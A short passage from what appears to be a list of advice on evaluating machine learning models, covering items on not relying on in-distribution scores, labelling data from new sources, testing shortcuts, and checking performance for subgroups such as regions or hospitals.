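6. **If agreement is scattered, don't rely on the ID score alone.** Label data from the new source, or at least from another unfamiliar one, and test any shortcut that the training data might encourage.
7. **Check important groups separately.** A model can be the best on average and still be a poor choice for one region, hospital or kind of patient.
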